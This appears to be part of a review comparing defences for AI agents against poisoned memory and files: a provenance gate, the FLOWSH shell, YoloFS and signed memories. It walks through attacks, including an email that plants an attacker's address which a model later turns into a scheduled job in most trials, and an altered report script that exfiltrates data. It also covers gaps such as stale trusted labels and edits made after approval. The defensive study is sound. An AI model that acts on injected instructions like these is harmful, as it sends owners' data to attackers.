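Maloyan and Namiot write about harmful content that enters an agent's memory or files and takes effect much later. In their main example, a stranger's email recommends a daily health check and includes a web address that the attacker controls. The agent saves a note about it. Days later, the owner asks the agent to set up the check, and the agent creates a scheduled job that reports to that address, which the owner never chose.

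Their proposed software tags each incoming item with the channel it arrived through, the person or account that sent it, and the device. The owner chooses which combinations of person and device to trust. Anything the agent makes from several items inherits all their tags, so the note about the email keeps the sender's tag even if the model rewords every sentence.

The gate makes its decision just before a consequential action, meaning one whose effects leave the agent's own process, last beyond the session or change something that others will read. Examples include running most shell commands, saving a lasting file, scheduling a job and sending a message. The gate collects the tags of everything the model has seen in the session, plus anything the action refers to. It allows the action only if

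all of those sources are trusted, or the owner has approved this exact action.

An approval works once and expires after a set time. It arrives through a separate secured channel that the model can't write to, so an agent can't approve its own request. In the example, the scheduled job depends partly on the stranger's email, so the gate blocks it until the owner approves that job with that address.

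Under this rule, once an agent has read one untrusted web page, every later consequential action in the session needs approval, even if it is unrelated to the page.

### What was built and what was argued

The researchers built the gate's decision rules and five of the ten connections it needs to an agent's software, enough to cover scheduled jobs. They did not build the connections that would check shell commands, file writes and outgoing messages. To check an altered report script, the gate would need at least the connection for shell commands.

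The paper reports 42 tests, all of them ordinary software tests. Of these, 23 check the decision rules, and 13 check that the lines of OpenClaw's code cited in the paper exist. Three replay a recorded attack on a mock system. The last three run the five connections with simplified stand-ins for parts of OpenClaw. In these tests, the gate blocked the scheduled job from the example and allowed a harmless one.

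In a separate trial, the researchers gave an unnamed model OpenClaw's written warning about untrusted content, along with the saved note and the owner's request. The model created the job with the attacker's address in 19 of 20 attempts, and in 7 of 10 attempts in a two-stage version. This is good evidence that the warning isn't enough, and a reason to put the check outside the model. The researchers didn't run a comparison without the warning, so it's unclear whether the warning helped.

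The paper also sketches a proof that the gate allows an action only when its sources are trusted or the owner has freshly approved it. This almost restates the rule, and the difficulty is in the seven assumptions, one of which is that every relevant read and write passes through the gate's connections. Maloyan and Namiot have not yet measured how many attacks a working gate would stop or how much ordinary work it would block, but they have published a plan for doing so that includes 50 harmless tasks.

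### An altered report script under both designs

Suppose the sales office tests both designs with a harmless altered version of weekly_report. The script writes the usual report with one wrong total and adds an empty file to the folder of closed accounts, which is inside the project. It also tries to read a dummy password file in Maria's home folder and sends the word "test" to an outside server.

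YoloFS would hold back the report and the empty file. The agent would probably notice the empty file, since producing a sales report shouldn't create one there. The wrong total is harder to notice because the report was supposed to change. YoloFS would prompt for permission before the script read the dummy password, but it wouldn't stop the test message.

With the missing connections in place, the gate's response would depend on the script's tags. If they showed that an untrusted person had made the last edit, the gate would block the script before it did any of these things. It would also block the script if that person's edit was useful. If the tags listed only trusted people, the gate would allow the script to run. It would also allow the message if everything else in the session was trusted.

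YoloFS shows the empty file no matter who edited the script, but it can't unsend the message. The gate can block the message before it is sent only if the tags are correct.

### A trusted label on changed contents

A gate that relies on a provenance record can make the same mistake that Wei and colleagues attribute to Sonnet. Suppose the record lists weekly_report as Maria's work and therefore trusted. If someone replaces the file's contents and the record stays the same, the gate will treat the new code as Maria's. It would do this on every run, whereas a model might open the script on some runs.

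This could happen if someone edits the file with a program that the gate doesn't monitor. Maloyan and Namiot's proof assumes this can't happen. Their design treats material with no record as untrusted, but that safeguard wouldn't help because the altered file still has its old record.

Like a hash baseline, the label could also be wrong from the start. If an attacker altered a script before the owner labeled the files, the owner would mark the harmful version as trusted.

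An owner's approval may have a similar gap. It covers the command, its target and the identifiers of its sources. Unless a file's identifier changes with its contents, someone could alter the script between the approval and the run, and the approval would still apply. They would have little time to do this, because approvals expire and work only once.

*FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial solution that uses labels and holds back changes. FLOWSH is a shell, the program through which an agent runs commands. It monitors which files and servers a command uses. When the command changes a file, FLOWSH gives that file the most restrictive combination of its old label and the labels of those files and servers. If an agent reads an untrusted web page and then edits weekly_report, the script is labelled untrusted despite its familiar name, and the label stays with it in later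 sessions.

FLOWSH checks file changes after a command finishes, when it can still discard them. It checks network requests before sending them, which covers the main gap in YoloFS. Kim and colleagues tested FLOWSH with GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 office tasks, three times each, and on attacks based on 11 of them. With nobody available to give approvals, it blocked all 40 attack runs in which the hostile text reached the model, but it completed only 59% of ordinary task runs, compared with 94% for an agent with no restrictions. It completed all 18 runs that used only trusted material and 12 of the 33 on tasks with untrusted material.

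FLOWSH completed 88% of ordinary runs, with 1.2 approvals per completed task, when a simulated user answered its requests. The simulated user always refused actions influenced by an attack and approved everything else. Real users are less discerning. Kim and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that people approve about 93% of Claude Code's prompts.

FLOWSH's labels can still be outdated, because it trusts programs outside its sandbox. If Tom's text editor overwrites weekly_report in place, the file will normally keep its stored label. The policy in the tests let a command send even confidential data anywhere if everything the command had used was trusted. An altered script with an old trusted label could therefore send the office's sales figures to a stranger without a prompt. The tests did not cover this case, because the attacks in them arrived as untrusted text in places such as emails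 and web pages.

The safest fix is to make trust apply to a file's exact contents. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) proposes signed memory entries that include a hash, so that any change invalidates the signature. *PerMIT* (2026) never changes a stored memory or its label in place. An untrusted entry becomes trusted only when the user sees its text and confirms it, which creates a new trusted copy. Both designs are for memories, but the same rule would suit scripts. Maria's approval would cover only the version she saw, and Tom's next edit would start as untrusted, as under an integrity check.

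Labels also have to stay attached when models paraphrase or combine material. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) warns that they can get lost, but that treating everything derived from an untrusted source as untrusted could block much useful work. FLOWSH's results without approvals suggest that it would block a lot.

Even an accurate, current label only identifies a source. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) points out that untrusted material may be correct and trusted material may be wrong. Tom, a trusted colleague, made a mistake when he edited the totals module. A perfect record would have listed him as the editor, and the gate would still have let the wrong total through.
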